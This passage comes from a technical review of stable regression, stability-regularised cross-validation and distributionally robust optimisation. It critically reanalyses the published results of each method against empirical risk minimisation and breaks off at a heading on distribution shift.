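Here $\Gamma$ is the absolute value for the Lasso and the square for ridge regression. The opponent always picks the $k$ largest absolute residuals, so the method minimises their sum plus the penalty. The sum of these residuals divided by $k$ is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the absolute loss with tail fraction $\alpha = k/n$. Using the dual form of CVaR, the problem becomes a linear programme if there is no penalty or a Lasso penalty, and a convex quadratic programme if there is a ridge penalty. At $k=n$ stable regression is least absolute deviations, the empirical risk minimisation (ERM) fit for absolute loss, and at $k=1$ it minimises the largest absolute residual. A 50/50 split into training and validation data corresponds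 to $\alpha = 1/2$.

For four trains that were 1, 2, 3 and 10 minutes late, an intercept-only fit predicts a delay of 5.5 minutes at $k=1$ and 2.5 minutes at $k=3$. At $k=2$, every prediction from 2 to 6 minutes is optimal, because the two largest residuals belong to the least and most delayed trains, and moving the prediction within this range lowers one residual by as much as it raises the other. The analyst's prediction therefore depends on the software, which is a drawback in a method meant to reduce arbitrary variation.

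### The reported gains

Bertsimas and Paskov used ten datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, with 23 to 4,177 rows, and two synthetic datasets. In each of 1,000 repetitions they held out a random tenth of the data for testing. The baseline minimised the absolute residuals on a random subset containing between 50 and 90 per cent of the remaining data, and stable regression set $k$ to the same number of points. They ran both methods with and without the Lasso penalty. For the Lasso they added a second baseline, cross-validation, which splits the data into five or ten parts and holds out each part in turn.

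The table gives the average improvements. The first two columns of figures compare stable regression with a random split of the same proportions. The last two compare its 80/20 version with five-fold cross-validation and its 90/10 version with ten-fold cross-validation.

| Measure | Random 50/50 | Random 90/10 | 5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared test error, no penalty | 15.12% | 1.00% | | |
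| Squared test error, Lasso | 10.82% | 0.31% | 0.75% | 0.43% |
| Variation of the test error, no penalty | 111.61% | 1.14% | | |
| Variation of the test error, Lasso | 18.84% | 0.34% | 1.24% | 0.36% |
| Variation of the coefficients, no penalty | 8.30% | 1.33% | | |
| Variation of the coefficients, Lasso | 47.57% | 0.75% | 0.64% | 0.95% |
| Variation of the penalty weight, Lasso | 5.83% | 29.10% | 26.19% | 22.15% |

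"Variation" means the standard deviation over the repetitions. The detailed results show that each percentage improvement is the baseline's excess over stable regression, divided by the value for stable regression and averaged over the ten real datasets. This is how an improvement can reach 111.61 per cent for a quantity that cannot fall below zero. As a percentage of the baseline's value, the reduction in test error at 50/50 was about 12 per cent rather than 15.

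Stable regression was also practical to run. It took two to three times as long as the random split at proportions from 50/50 to 70/30, and only 2 to 3 per cent longer at 80/20 and 90/10.

### Why the random splits did worse

Without a penalty there is nothing to validate, so the baseline discards the validation points. On the Housing dataset, with 506 rows and 13 features, the 50/50 baseline fits its coefficients to about 228 observations. Stable regression can use all 455 that remain after removing the test set, because any of them can enter the worst half. Its improvement over the baseline shrinks from 15 per cent to 1 per cent as the discarded share falls from a half to a tenth, as one would expect if the extra data were responsible. Bertsimas and Paskov offer another explanation, that the opponent has the most splits to choose from at 50/50. They did not include a baseline that fits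 least absolute deviations to all 455 observations, which would have separated the two explanations.

Bertsimas and Paskov call cross-validation the fairer comparison, and the gain in accuracy over it is below 1 per cent. Even so, their version of cross-validation is at a disadvantage. Analysts usually refit the model on all the training data after choosing the penalty weight, but Bertsimas and Paskov kept the coefficients from the fold with the lowest validation error. Their five-fold model for Housing was therefore fitted to about 364 observations instead of all 455. For least squares with normal noise, estimating 13 coefficients from $n$ observations adds roughly $13/n$ of the noise variance to the risk, or 3.6 per cent at 364 observations and 2.9 per cent at 455. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is about as large as the average gain of 0.75 per cent over five-fold cross-validation.

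Stable regression sets its penalty weight using the error on a validation set, which consists of the points the opponent leaves out of the training set. These points have the smallest residuals, so the error on them is a poor guide to the error on new data.

Some of the averages also depend heavily on a single dataset. The next table shows five of them recomputed from the published values without the most influential dataset.

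| Average improvement | All ten datasets | Without one | Dataset removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error, no penalty, 50/50 | 15% | 10% | Space Shuttle |
| Variation of the test error, no penalty, 50/50 | 112% | 25% | Ecoli |
| Variation of the coefficients, no penalty, 50/50 | 8% | 1% | Forest Fires |
| Variation of the penalty weight, against 5-fold | 26% | −3% | Abalone |
| Variation of the penalty weight, against 10-fold | 22% | −4% | Abalone |

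The Space Shuttle dataset has only 23 rows. On Ecoli, the standard deviation of the test error fell from 4.28 to 0.43, which counts as an improvement of almost 900 per cent. The largest advantage over cross-validation, in the penalty weight, comes entirely from the Abalone dataset and reverses without it. Averaging percentage improvements makes such results more likely. If a method halved the variation on one dataset and doubled it on another, its average improvement would be 25 per cent.

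The 47.57 per cent figure for the Lasso coefficients is also fragile because most of it comes from standard deviations between 0.001 and 0.004, published to three decimals. On Forest Fires, a change from 0.003 to 0.001 counts as 200 per cent, and rounding could account for much of that.

Bertsimas and Paskov write that stable regression did better "in all cases", but their results contain exceptions. Without a penalty, the test error on Computer Hardware varied slightly more under stable regression at the 70/30, 80/20 and 90/10 splits. At the 50/50 split, the unpenalised coefficients varied more under stable regression on Concrete, Glass and Housing. The Lasso coefficients varied more under stable regression than under ten-fold cross-validation on four of the ten datasets.

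Variation in the test error is a weak measure of stability, because a new random test set changes the error even if the coefficients stay the same. Variation in the coefficients is more informative, but two random 90 per cent subsets of one dataset share about nine tenths of their points, so all the reported variation is smaller than two analysts with separate samples would see. Read cautiously, the experiments show that stable regression beats a method that wastes data and roughly matches cross-validation in accuracy and coefficient stability.

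### Large residuals can be informative or noisy

Estimating a single location, such as the typical delay of a train, shows when emphasising large residuals should help. For an odd $k$, the stable regression estimate is the midpoint between the $j$th smallest and the $j$th largest response, where $j=(k+1)/2$. Just to the right of this midpoint, the $k$ largest residuals belong to $j$ low responses and $j-1$ high ones, so moving further right increases their sum. Just to the left, they belong to $j-1$ low responses and $j$ high ones, so moving further left also increases the sum. Lowering $k$ moves the estimate from the median towards the midpoint of the smallest and largest responses.

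The variance of these estimates depends on the shape of the noise. With $n=100$, the values are approximately as follows.

| Estimate | Uniform noise of width 1 | Standard normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Median ($k=100$) | 0.0024 | 0.015 |
| $k=51$ | 0.0013 | 0.012 |
| $k=21$ | 0.0005 | 0.016 |
| $k=11$ | 0.0003 | 0.022 |
| Midpoint of the extremes ($k=1$) | 0.00005 | 0.09 |
| Mean (least squares) | 0.0008 | 0.01 |

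When the noise is uniform, the smallest and largest of 100 responses typically lie within a few hundredths of the ends of its range. Their midpoint therefore locates the centre very precisely, with a variance about 17 times smaller than that of the mean. The midpoint's variance is exactly $1/(2(n+1)(n+2))$, against $1/(12n)$ for the mean, so its advantage grows with the sample size. Normal noise has no such limits, so the extremes move a lot from one sample to the next, and the variance of their midpoint is about nine times that of the mean for 100 responses. That variance falls only in proportion to $1/\log n$, so even a huge sample reduces it little.

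The column for normal noise also suggests why stable regression did well at moderate values of $k$. The median uses little of the information in normal data, and giving more weight to the outer half lowers its variance from 0.015 to 0.012. This is still worse than the mean, so emphasising large residuals reduces a weakness of absolute loss but does not improve on the best ordinary fit. More than four fifths of the advantage over a random split comes from the additional data. The median of a random 50 of the 100 observations has a variance of about 0.031. Using all 100 lowers it to 0.015, and choosing $k=51$ lowers it further to 0.012. Bertsimas and Paskov report very similar improvements with squared loss, which the weakness of the median cannot explain, and this also points to the amount of data.

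The same point applies to their evidence about feature selection. They simulated data with normal noise in which only some features mattered, limited the number of non-zero coefficients, and compared the 70/30 version with cross-validation. When the number of relevant features was known, stable regression identified more of them as the sample grew, until it found them all. When cross-validation had to estimate that number, ordinary fitting found slightly more relevant features than stable regression in the smallest samples and fewer in larger ones. Stable regression selected a smaller share of irrelevant features at every sample size. Finding the right features in every sample is a useful kind of stability. But both methods minimised absolute residuals, and with normal noise a tail fraction of 0.7 lowers the variance of a location estimate by almost a fifth compared with the median. Least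 squares would have been a harder baseline to beat, because it is best suited to normal noise.

Stable regression can increase the variance of the estimate when the noise differs between observations. Suppose the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for half of the 100 responses and 3 for the other half. Large residuals then come mostly from the noisier half, so stable regression gives those responses more weight, whereas an analyst who knew which responses were noisier would give them less. The variance is about a sixth higher at $k=51$ than for the median, although $k=51$ lowered it when all the responses had the same noise distribution.

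Bertsimas and Paskov applied their method to more than 100,000 observations of diabetes patients, predicting each patient's next reading of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. They then trained a decision tree to recognise the points in the hardest training set, which it did with 90 per cent accuracy. One branch contained patients whose earlier readings had differed widely. Bertsimas and Paskov value the tree as a description of which patients the model predicts poorly, and it is useful for that. But if these patients are hard to predict because their blood sugar fluctuates at random, concentrating the fit on them will make the coefficients vary more from sample to sample. If they are hard to predict because the linear model misses something systematic about them, the emphasis may be worth the extra variation.

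### Putting stability into cross-validation

Stable regression aims to reduce variation indirectly, by changing the loss. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, measure this variation and add it to the criterion for choosing a model's settings, such as its penalty weight. They are concerned that when cross-validation picks the settings with the lowest estimated error out of many candidates, those settings rank first partly by luck. They therefore look for a second criterion that luck affects less.

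For settings $\theta$, let $f_\theta$ be the model fitted to all the training data and $f_\theta^{(-j)}$ the model fitted without fold $j$. The instability of the settings is

$$\hat\mu(\theta)=\max_j\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big|\ell\big(y_i-f_\theta^{(-j)}(x_i)\big)-\ell\big(y_i-f_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big| .$$

The analyst removes each fold in turn, refits the model, and averages the absolute changes in loss over all the observations. The measure is the largest of these averages. The method chooses the settings that minimise the cross-validation error plus $\lambda\hat\mu(\theta)$. An outer round of cross-validation chooses $\lambda$ from a list that includes zero, so the method can fall back on ordinary cross-validation.

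A theorem motivates the criterion. For a loss between 0 and $M$, with high probability and for all candidates at once, the risk is at most the cross-validation error plus a term that grows with $\hat\mu(\theta)$ and a term shared by all candidates. If two candidates have equal cross-validation error, the more stable one has the smaller bound. With 500 observations, five folds, 100 candidates and 95 per cent confidence, the term shared by all candidates is alone 22 per cent of the largest possible loss. Because the bound is this loose, Cory-Wright and Gómez do not take $\lambda$ from the theorem.

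Nor does a more stable candidate always have a lower risk, as they prove for a choice between two ridge penalties. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the true coefficients have mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. In large samples, ridge regression divides each least-squares coefficient by $1+\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the effective penalty. With $s=n\tau^2/\sigma^2$ as the ratio of signal to noise, the mean squared error of a coefficient, relative to $\tau^2$, is

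$$\frac{\kappa^2+1/s}{(1+\kappa)^2}.$$

The first part is squared bias and the second is variance. With a heavy penalty of $\kappa=10$, the error is 0.83 at both $s=1$ and $s=10$, while with a tiny penalty of $\kappa=0.001$ it falls from 1.00 to 0.10. The heavy penalty is therefore better at $s=1$ and far worse at $s=10$, and the two are equal at $s\approx1.2$. The stability term favours the heavy penalty, so on average it helps below this threshold and does harm above it. In simulations with only 20 observations and 20 features, the threshold was much higher, near $s=27$, or 19 with correlated features. The stability term lowered the test error by up to 6 per cent in noisy data and raised it by up to 2 per cent when the signal was strong.

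On 13 real regression datasets, with ten train/test splits each, the method lowered the average test error by 5.6 per cent for sparse ridge regression and 6.8 per cent for regression trees. Sparse ridge regression combines a ridge penalty, a Lasso penalty and a limit on the number of features, and regression trees predict by splitting the data into groups. The averages weight datasets equally and use ratios in a way that does not favour either method.

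The gain for sparse ridge regression comes from four datasets: Steam, Alcohol2, Bardet and Vessel. The first two have 25 and 44 rows, and the other two have more features than rows. The error was unchanged on another four datasets and slightly to moderately higher on the remaining five. The gain for trees is broader. The error fell on nine datasets, although it rose by a third on Steam. The theory predicts a benefit on small or noisy datasets, but ten splits of 25 rows give very imprecise estimates of it.

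Adding the stability term raised the typical computing time for sparse ridge regression from 35 seconds to about 610. Cory-Wright and Gómez tested whether it would be better to use that time to repeat ordinary cross-validation with 20 different partitions and average the results. This lowered the error by 3.1 per cent for sparse ridge regression and raised it by 2.7 per cent for trees, so the stability term provides a benefit that averaging over partitions does not.

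They also tested an older rule, estimation stability with cross-validation. It considers only candidate settings that use no more features than the cross-validation choice, and picks those whose predictions vary least. For sparse ridge regression it reduced $\hat\mu$ by 27.5 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent for their own method, but its test error was 24.7 per cent higher than that of ordinary cross-validation. On the Housing data the error rose from 25.8 to 36.2. The models it chose hardly changed between samples because they left out much of the signal.

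## Generalisation when training and test data share a distribution

When the source and target distributions are the same, a model's risk differs from its training loss only because of sampling noise. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then minimises a direct estimate of the risk. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises a different objective, so its supporters need to explain why the resulting model should predict at least as well.

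### The usual argument

For a Wasserstein ball, the argument has three steps:

1. With high probability, the ball around the sample contains the source.
2. The worst-case risk of every model is then at least as high as its true risk.
3. The robust model has the lowest worst-case risk, so it predicts well.

Step 2 follows from step 1, but a ball that contains the source must be very large when the data have many dimensions. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite Fournier and Guillin's result that the necessary radius shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of features plus one for the response. With ten features, halving the radius takes $2^{11}$, or 2,048, times as many observations.

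A sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty. Suppose ten independent features are uniform between −1 and 1, and distance is the maximum norm. With 1,000 observations, the regions within 0.4 of a sample point fill at most $1{,}000\times0.4^{10}$, or about 10 per cent, of the space. At least about 90 per cent of the probability mass must therefore move more than 0.4 to turn the sample into the source distribution. Summing over all distances shows that an order-2 Wasserstein ball around the sample needs a radius of at least 0.46 to contain the source. A million observations reduce this minimum only to 0.23. A radius of 0.46 makes the regression almost useless because, by the threshold that Stefansson and colleagues derived, the robust fit sets every coefficient to zero unless some feature has a correlation of more than 0.79 with the response.

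If only the features can change, every distribution in the ball keeps the sample's responses, so a ball of any radius excludes a data-generating distribution with continuous responses.

### Smaller balls that need not contain the source

The worst-case risk can exceed the true risk even if the source distribution lies outside the ball. A linear model's loss depends on each observation only through the residual, which is a single number. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* therefore replaces the ball of distributions over the features and response with a ball of distributions over the residual alone. The new radius is the original radius times the dual norm of the coefficients, including the −1 that multiplies the response. In one dimension, the empirical distribution typically approaches the source distribution at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, so a radius of that order is enough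 for the worst-case risk to exceed the true risk for any fixed set of coefficients.

But the fitted coefficients depend on the sample, so the bound has to hold for all candidate models at once. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues achieve this by limiting the coefficients the regression may use, which gives a bound that shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. For quantile regression, the 2026 paper proves an $n^{-1/2}$ bound for every order of the Wasserstein distance and requires only that certain moments of the data are finite.

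The profile method of Blanchet and colleagues sets the radius to a high percentile of the distance between the sample and the nearest distribution under which the true coefficients would be optimal. Suppose the task is to predict a train's delay with a single number under squared loss, so that the optimal prediction is the mean. The nearest distribution with the true mean is the sample with every delay shifted by the error of the sample mean. For 100 delays with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, this error is below 0.98 minutes in about 95 per cent of samples, so the radius is 0.98 minutes.

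In a regression, the true coefficients are optimal under squared loss if their residuals are uncorrelated with the features. In a sample, small correlations arise by chance, and removing them requires moving the empirical distribution a distance of order $n^{-1/2}$, however many features there are. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit Blanchet and colleagues with showing that radii of this order are asymptotically optimal for the ball around the empirical distribution, although such balls are too small to contain the source distribution with any fixed level of confidence.

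Rui Gao's *Finite-sample guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization: Breaking the curse of dimensionality* (2023) also avoids the slow rate. But according to Stefansson and colleagues, Gao's bounds require a loss with a limited slope, which excludes squared loss. They add that a 2026 bound by Wu and co-authors covers squared loss but shrinks only at the rate $n^{-1/(2p)}$ for order $p$. At order 2 this is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

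### A bound on the risk is not an advantage over ERM

Even if the worst-case risk is a valid upper bound for every model, the model with the lowest bound may not have the lowest risk. In the earlier regression with one feature and a radius of 0.6, the robust slope of 0.25 has a worst-case risk of 1.96, against 2.56 for the least-squares slope. But if the source distribution resembles the sample, the true risk is about 1.56 for the robust slope and 1 for the least-squares slope, so the robust model predicts worse despite its lower bound.

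ERM also has a regret guarantee. Suppose the training loss and the risk differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every model in the class, and let $\beta^\circ$ be the coefficients with the lowest risk. The risk of the ERM fit is at most its training loss plus $\varepsilon$. The fit's training loss is no higher than the training loss of $\beta^\circ$, which is at most the risk of $\beta^\circ$ plus $\varepsilon$. The regret of ERM is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.

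The same steps for an order-1 Wasserstein fit give an upper bound on regret of $2\varepsilon+\delta L\|\beta^\circ\|_*$, where $\delta$ is the radius and $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss. If the penalty is large enough to cover the gap between training loss and risk, the bound falls to $\varepsilon+\delta L\|\beta^\circ\|_*$. For linear models with bounded coefficients, $\varepsilon$ is typically of order $n^{-1/2}$, so both methods have guarantees of the same order. Proving that one method is better would also require a lower bound on the other's regret.

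### Error bounds for Wasserstein linear regression

Stefansson and colleagues proved bounds in 2026 for squared loss and every order from 2 to infinity. They assume that the response is a linear function of the features plus noise, $y=X\beta^\circ+\epsilon$, and measure the in-sample error $\frac1n\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^\circ)\|_2^2$. This is the regret when the model predicts new responses for the same feature values as in the training sample, so it does not cover predictions for new feature values. At order 2, the result is

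$$\frac1n\|X(\hat\beta-\beta^\circ)\|_2^2\;\le\;6\,s_\epsilon\,\delta\,\|\beta^\circ\|_*+2\delta^2\|\beta^\circ\|_*^2\qquad\text{if}\qquad \delta>\frac{2\|X^\top\epsilon\|}{\sqrt n\,\|\epsilon\|_2},$$

where $s_\epsilon$ is the root mean square of the noise. If the noise is normal and no feature value exceeds $M$ in size, a radius proportional to $M\sqrt{\log(d/\gamma)/n}$ satisfies the condition with high probability. In this formula, $d$ is the number of features and a smaller $\gamma$ gives more confidence. The error then shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. The radius depends little on the number of features. At 96 per cent confidence, going from 10 features to 1,000 raises it by only 29 per cent.

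If movement is measured in the maximum norm, the error shrinks at the faster rate $n^{-1}$ under two further conditions. One is that the true model is sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero. The other, the restricted eigenvalue condition, requires that noticeably different coefficients give noticeably different predictions, at least when the differences are concentrated on a few features. The two thermometers that always agree violate this condition.

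Simulations reproduced both rates. With ten independent features, five of them relevant, the error fell in proportion to $1/n$. With two correlated features that violate the restricted eigenvalue condition, it fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The order of the Wasserstein distance made little difference.

The expected in-sample error of least squares is exactly $\sigma^2d/n$ whenever there are at least as many observations as features and no feature is redundant, regardless of how correlated the features are. In the simulation with two correlated features, this equals $0.5/n$, so with enough data least squares would have been more accurate than the robust fit. The robust bounds are more useful when there are nearly as many features as observations, or more, because least squares can then fit the noise completely, whereas the robust bounds depend on $d$ mainly through its logarithm. The ordinary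 Lasso has similar guarantees, so this advantage comes from the penalty.

The constants are also too large for the prescribed radius to be useful in practice with moderate samples. For the simulation with ten features and 1,000 observations, the formula gives a radius of at least 0.29 at 96 per cent confidence. At order 2, the robust fit typically sets all ten coefficients to zero once the radius reaches about 0.26. The general bound on the error is 52, while a model that always predicts zero has an error of about 15. With a million observations, the radius falls to 0.009, far below the 0.23 needed for the ball to contain the source.

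### Why the radius does not depend on the noise level

In a sample, noise is always slightly correlated with the features, and this pulls the fitted coefficients away from their true values. A penalty prevents this only if it rises faster than the training error falls as the coefficients move to fit the noise. For the ordinary Lasso, the gradient of the mean squared error at the true coefficients is $-2X^\top\epsilon/n$. If the noise doubles, the gradient doubles, so the analyst must double the penalty weight. But the analyst needs residuals from a good model to estimate the noise level, and needs the penalty weight to fit that model.

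The order-2 robust fit minimises the root mean squared error plus the penalty. At the true coefficients, the slope of the root mean squared error is

$$-\frac{X^\top\epsilon}{\sqrt n\,\|\epsilon\|_2}.$$

The noise appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its scale cancels. The same ratio appears in the earlier condition on the radius. Stefansson and colleagues proved that the scale also cancels at every higher order, including in adversarial training. The analyst therefore needs to know the sample size and the range of the features, but not the noise level. The fitted model's error still grows with the noise.

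### An example where ERM learns more slowly

Duchi and Namkoong constructed a problem in which DRO provably beats ERM. The task is to predict a response of −1, 0 or 1 with a single number under absolute loss. The response is 0 with probability $1/\sqrt n$, and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is the median, 0, and any other prediction $\theta$ between −1 and 1 has a regret of $|\theta|/\sqrt n$.

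ERM predicts 1 when more than half of the observed responses are 1. With 100 observations, it predicts either 1 or −1 in about 27 per cent of samples, with a regret of 0.1. The problem persists in larger samples because the gap between the probability of a 1 and one half shrinks as fast as the sampling noise. Duchi and Namkoong proved that ERM's regret is at least $1/\sqrt n$ with a probability that stays above 8 per cent. The robust fit over a chi-square ball of radius $\rho/n$, with $\rho=3\log n$, has a regret of at most $45\log n/n$ with probability at least $1-4/n$.

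This can be explained by measuring each loss relative to the loss of predicting 0, as Duchi and Namkoong do. Predicting $\theta$ between 0 and 1 then changes the loss by $-\theta$ when the response is 1 and by $+\theta$ otherwise. The average loss may be slightly lower at a positive $\theta$, but the spread of the losses grows with $\theta$, and the chi-square ball penalises that spread. With 100 observations, the robust fit predicts a positive value only if at least 74 responses are 1, compared with 51 for ERM. This benefit appears at sample sizes far below the roughly 330,000 observations needed for the proven bound on the robust regret to fall below $1/\sqrt n$.

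The authors call the example "somewhat contrived". It measures losses relative to the best prediction, which requires knowing that prediction. This makes no difference to ERM, but it helps the robust fit because the best prediction's loss then has no spread. Ordinary penalties on the size of $\theta$ also beat ERM here, because they pull the prediction towards 0. They would lose this advantage if the responses were 9, 10 and 11, whereas the robust fit would move to 10. The example shows that penalising the spread of the loss can help when ERM is very sensitive to noise and the best model's loss varies unusually little, but few regressions have both properties.

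### Classification tests of the same method

Duchi and Namkoong also compared the chi-square ball with ERM on two classification tasks, where training and test data were random parts of the same dataset. The first task was to predict whether an HIV-1 enzyme cuts a given protein sequence. The data contain 6,590 sequences with 50,960 features, and the enzyme cuts about a fifth of the sequences. All the models used logistic loss and the same limit on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The table gives averages over 50 random splits.

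| Method | Test loss | Test error | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% |
| DRO, ρ = 100 | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% |
| DRO, ρ = 1,000 | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% |
| DRO, ρ = 10,000 | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% |

The robust classifiers made fewer errors than ERM, mainly on the rare class, but had a higher test loss, which estimates risk. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions. In classification, logistic loss is a stand-in for the error rate, so a method can do worse on one and better on the other. A regression judged by the loss it was trained on has no second measure that could improve while the loss gets worse.

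The fixed limit on the coefficients may also have favoured DRO. When Duchi and Namkoong relaxed this limit, the ordinary classifier performed as well as the one trained with both the limit and the chi-square ball.

The second task was to assign 804,414 Reuters news articles to four overlapping categories, with a tenth of the articles used for training. For economics, the rarest category, recall (the share of economics articles that the classifier found) rose from 67.6 per cent under ERM to 76.8 per cent at ρ = 100,000, while precision (the share of articles labelled as economics that were correctly labelled) fell from 89.0 to 86.6 per cent. Across all categories, recall rose by 2.5 percentage points and precision by 1.5. At ρ = 1,000,000, precision was lower than under ERM, both overall and for economics, where it was 74.8 per cent. The average logistic loss again increased with ρ.

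### With many observations and few parameters, ERM cannot be improved

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved a general result against DRO for large samples. It covers any method that has a tuning parameter $\lambda$ and reduces to ERM at $\lambda=0$, provided $\lambda$ shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Most penalties meet these conditions, as does DRO with a shrinking ball. The result also assumes that the number of parameters is fixed and that the solution depends smoothly on the data and on $\lambda$.

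Under these conditions, the error in the coefficients is approximately $Z+\lambda K$. The random vector $Z$ is the error of ERM, and the fixed vector $K$ is the direction in which the method moves the solution. Near the best coefficients, the risk is approximately quadratic, so with $H$ as its matrix of second derivatives the regret is

$$\tfrac12(Z+\lambda K)^\top H(Z+\lambda K)=\tfrac12Z^\top HZ+\lambda K^\top HZ+\tfrac12\lambda^2K^\top HK .$$

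The first term on the right is the regret of ERM. The last term is positive whenever the method moves the solution in a direction that affects the risk. The middle term can have either sign but averages to zero. In large samples $Z$ is approximately normal with mean zero, so $Z$ and $-Z$ are equally likely. Both give the same regret under ERM, and their middle terms cancel. The method therefore has higher average regret than ERM, and its regret is more variable.

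Lam expresses this as second-order stochastic dominance. For every nondecreasing convex function $f$, the expected value of $f(\text{regret})$ is at least as high for the modified method as for ERM, apart from terms that become negligible as the sample grows. This covers the average regret, the average squared regret and any other measure that penalises large regrets more heavily.

Suppose train delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 minutes and the model predicts a single constant under squared loss. The expected regret of ERM is $25/n$. According to Duchi and Namkoong's large-sample formula, robust regression with a chi-square ball of radius $\rho/n$ has the same prediction variance but adds a bias, which raises the expected regret to $25(1+\rho)/n$. When $\rho=3$, this regret is four times that of ERM. If the delays were symmetric around their mean, the bias would disappear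 and the two methods would have the same expected regret to this level of accuracy.

### Where the impossibility result does not apply

Penalties can beat ERM when the conditions of Lam's theorem fail, for example in a sparse model. The Lasso and the square-root Lasso set small coefficients to exactly zero, so their solutions do not change smoothly near zero. With uncorrelated features, the Lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. If this amount is one standard error, the expected squared error of a coefficient falls by 85 per cent when its true value is zero, and doubles when its true value is many standard errors from zero. If all the non-zero coefficients are that large, this shrinkage reduces the total error when fewer than about 46 per cent of the coefficients are non-zero. More data do not change these percentages.

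Ridge regression improves more on least squares when the model has many features relative to the sample size. Suppose $d$ uncorrelated features have coefficients of similar size and together explain half the variance in the response, with the rest due to noise. The regret of least squares is $\sigma^2d/n$, and ridge with the best penalty weight multiplies this by $n/(n+d)$ on average. With 1,000 observations, ridge reduces the regret by only 1 per cent if there are 10 features, but by a third if there are 500. For a fixed number of features, the improvement disappears as the sample grows, as Lam's theorem implies, but it persists if the number of features grows in proportion to the sample. The order-2 Wasserstein fit with the Euclidean norm yields the same set of models as ridge, so it can achieve the same gain with a suitable radius.

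Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler study this setting in *Wasserstein distributionally robust estimation in high dimensions* (2026), for Wasserstein balls of orders 1 and 2. They analyse how the estimates perform when the number of features is large relative to the sample size, and how to choose the best radius. Such an analysis can support DRO more strongly than an upper bound can, because it describes the error itself at each radius, including zero.

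Lam's theorem does not cover Duchi and Namkoong's median example, because absolute loss with three possible responses is not smooth and the source distribution changes as the sample grows. The theorem also does not rule out improvements in small samples, where the terms it neglects can matter.

### A theorem that DRO is optimal

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *From Data to Decisions: Distributionally Robust Optimization Is Optimal*, but they study a different question. They consider how to choose a model and also how to predict its risk. The analyst is disappointed if the model's true risk exceeds the predicted risk. Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$, up to lower-order factors, whatever distribution generates the data. Among the procedures that meet this requirement,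 they look for the one with the lowest predicted risk.

When the data can take only finitely many values, the best procedure minimises the worst-case risk over a Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball of radius $r$. Of all the procedures that meet the requirement, it gives the lowest predicted risk for every possible sample. This ball measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the KL ball that reweights the observed points, so it can include distributions with values that nobody has observed. If a train has never been late and $r=0.01$, the ball includes distributions in which it is late on up to 1 per cent of days. If it has been late on 20 per cent of days, the worst case is about 26 per cent.

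ERM fails the requirement. For a fixed model, the average loss on a large sample is below the true risk about half the time, which disappoints the analyst. But Van Parys and colleagues also point out that adding any positive constant to the average loss makes the probability of disappointment fall exponentially. Adding the same constant for every model changes the forecast but not the coefficients that ERM chooses, so it makes disappointment less likely without predicting the response more accurately.

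The theorems of Lam and Van Parys and colleagues are compatible because they use different criteria. Lam compares the true risk of the fitted models and lets the radius shrink to zero, whereas Van Parys and colleagues compare predicted risks and keep the radius fixed at $r$ as data accumulate. A fixed radius makes large disappointments very unlikely, but in general it stops the fitted model from converging to the best one. Van Parys and colleagues say their approach improves the true risk only implicitly, by minimising a tight upper bound on it. Lam's criterion is the relevant one for someone who only wants accurate predictions. The criterion of Van Parys and colleagues suits someone who must promise a limit on the error, such as a railway that pays a penalty if its forecasts are worse than it announced.

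*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (Villuendas, Besançon and Malick, 2026) reports that ERM tends to "over-promise and under-perform", while the Wasserstein solution does the reverse. The experiments covered traffic assignment and network design, not regression. Any worst-case objective would be expected to predict higher losses, so only the better performance on new data is evidence of generalisation.

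### Averaging over perturbations instead of taking the worst

If the worst case is too pessimistic, an analyst can keep the set of possible data errors and average the loss over it. Bertsimas and Ma (2023), in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, propose this for squared loss. They treat every error matrix $\Delta$ in the set as equally likely and minimise the average of $\|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\|_2^2$. When the set is symmetric, so that each error is as likely as its opposite, the terms that are linear in $\Delta$ cancel and the average becomes

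$$\|y-X\beta\|_2^2+\beta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^\top\Delta]\,\beta .$$

If the errors also have variance $v$ in every entry and are uncorrelated between features, the second term is $nv\sum_j\beta_j^2$. The problem is then exactly ridge regression, with a penalty weight determined by the shape and size of the set. Bertsimas and Ma calculate this weight for several kinds of set and show that the equivalence fails for asymmetric ones. For example, if a thermometer can only read too high, the average error is not zero and the linear terms remain.

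Training on the average loss over random feature errors shrinks the coefficients much less than training on the worst-case loss. In the regression with one feature, if each feature value may be wrong by up to 0.6 in either direction, a uniform error over this range has variance 0.12. Averaging over that error gives a slope of 0.89, compared with 0.29 for adversarial training.

Bertsimas and Ma report that averaging consistently predicted new data better than the worst-case version in simulations, with similar results on real datasets from the UCI repository. This comparison does not show that averaging beats ERM, and averaging has the same limits as any other ridge penalty.

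## Generalisation when the distribution changes

An ambiguity ball that shrinks as the sample grows eventually excludes a shifted target distribution. Handling distribution shift therefore requires either a fixed radius or an ambiguity set that reflects what is known about the shift.

### Three kinds of shift

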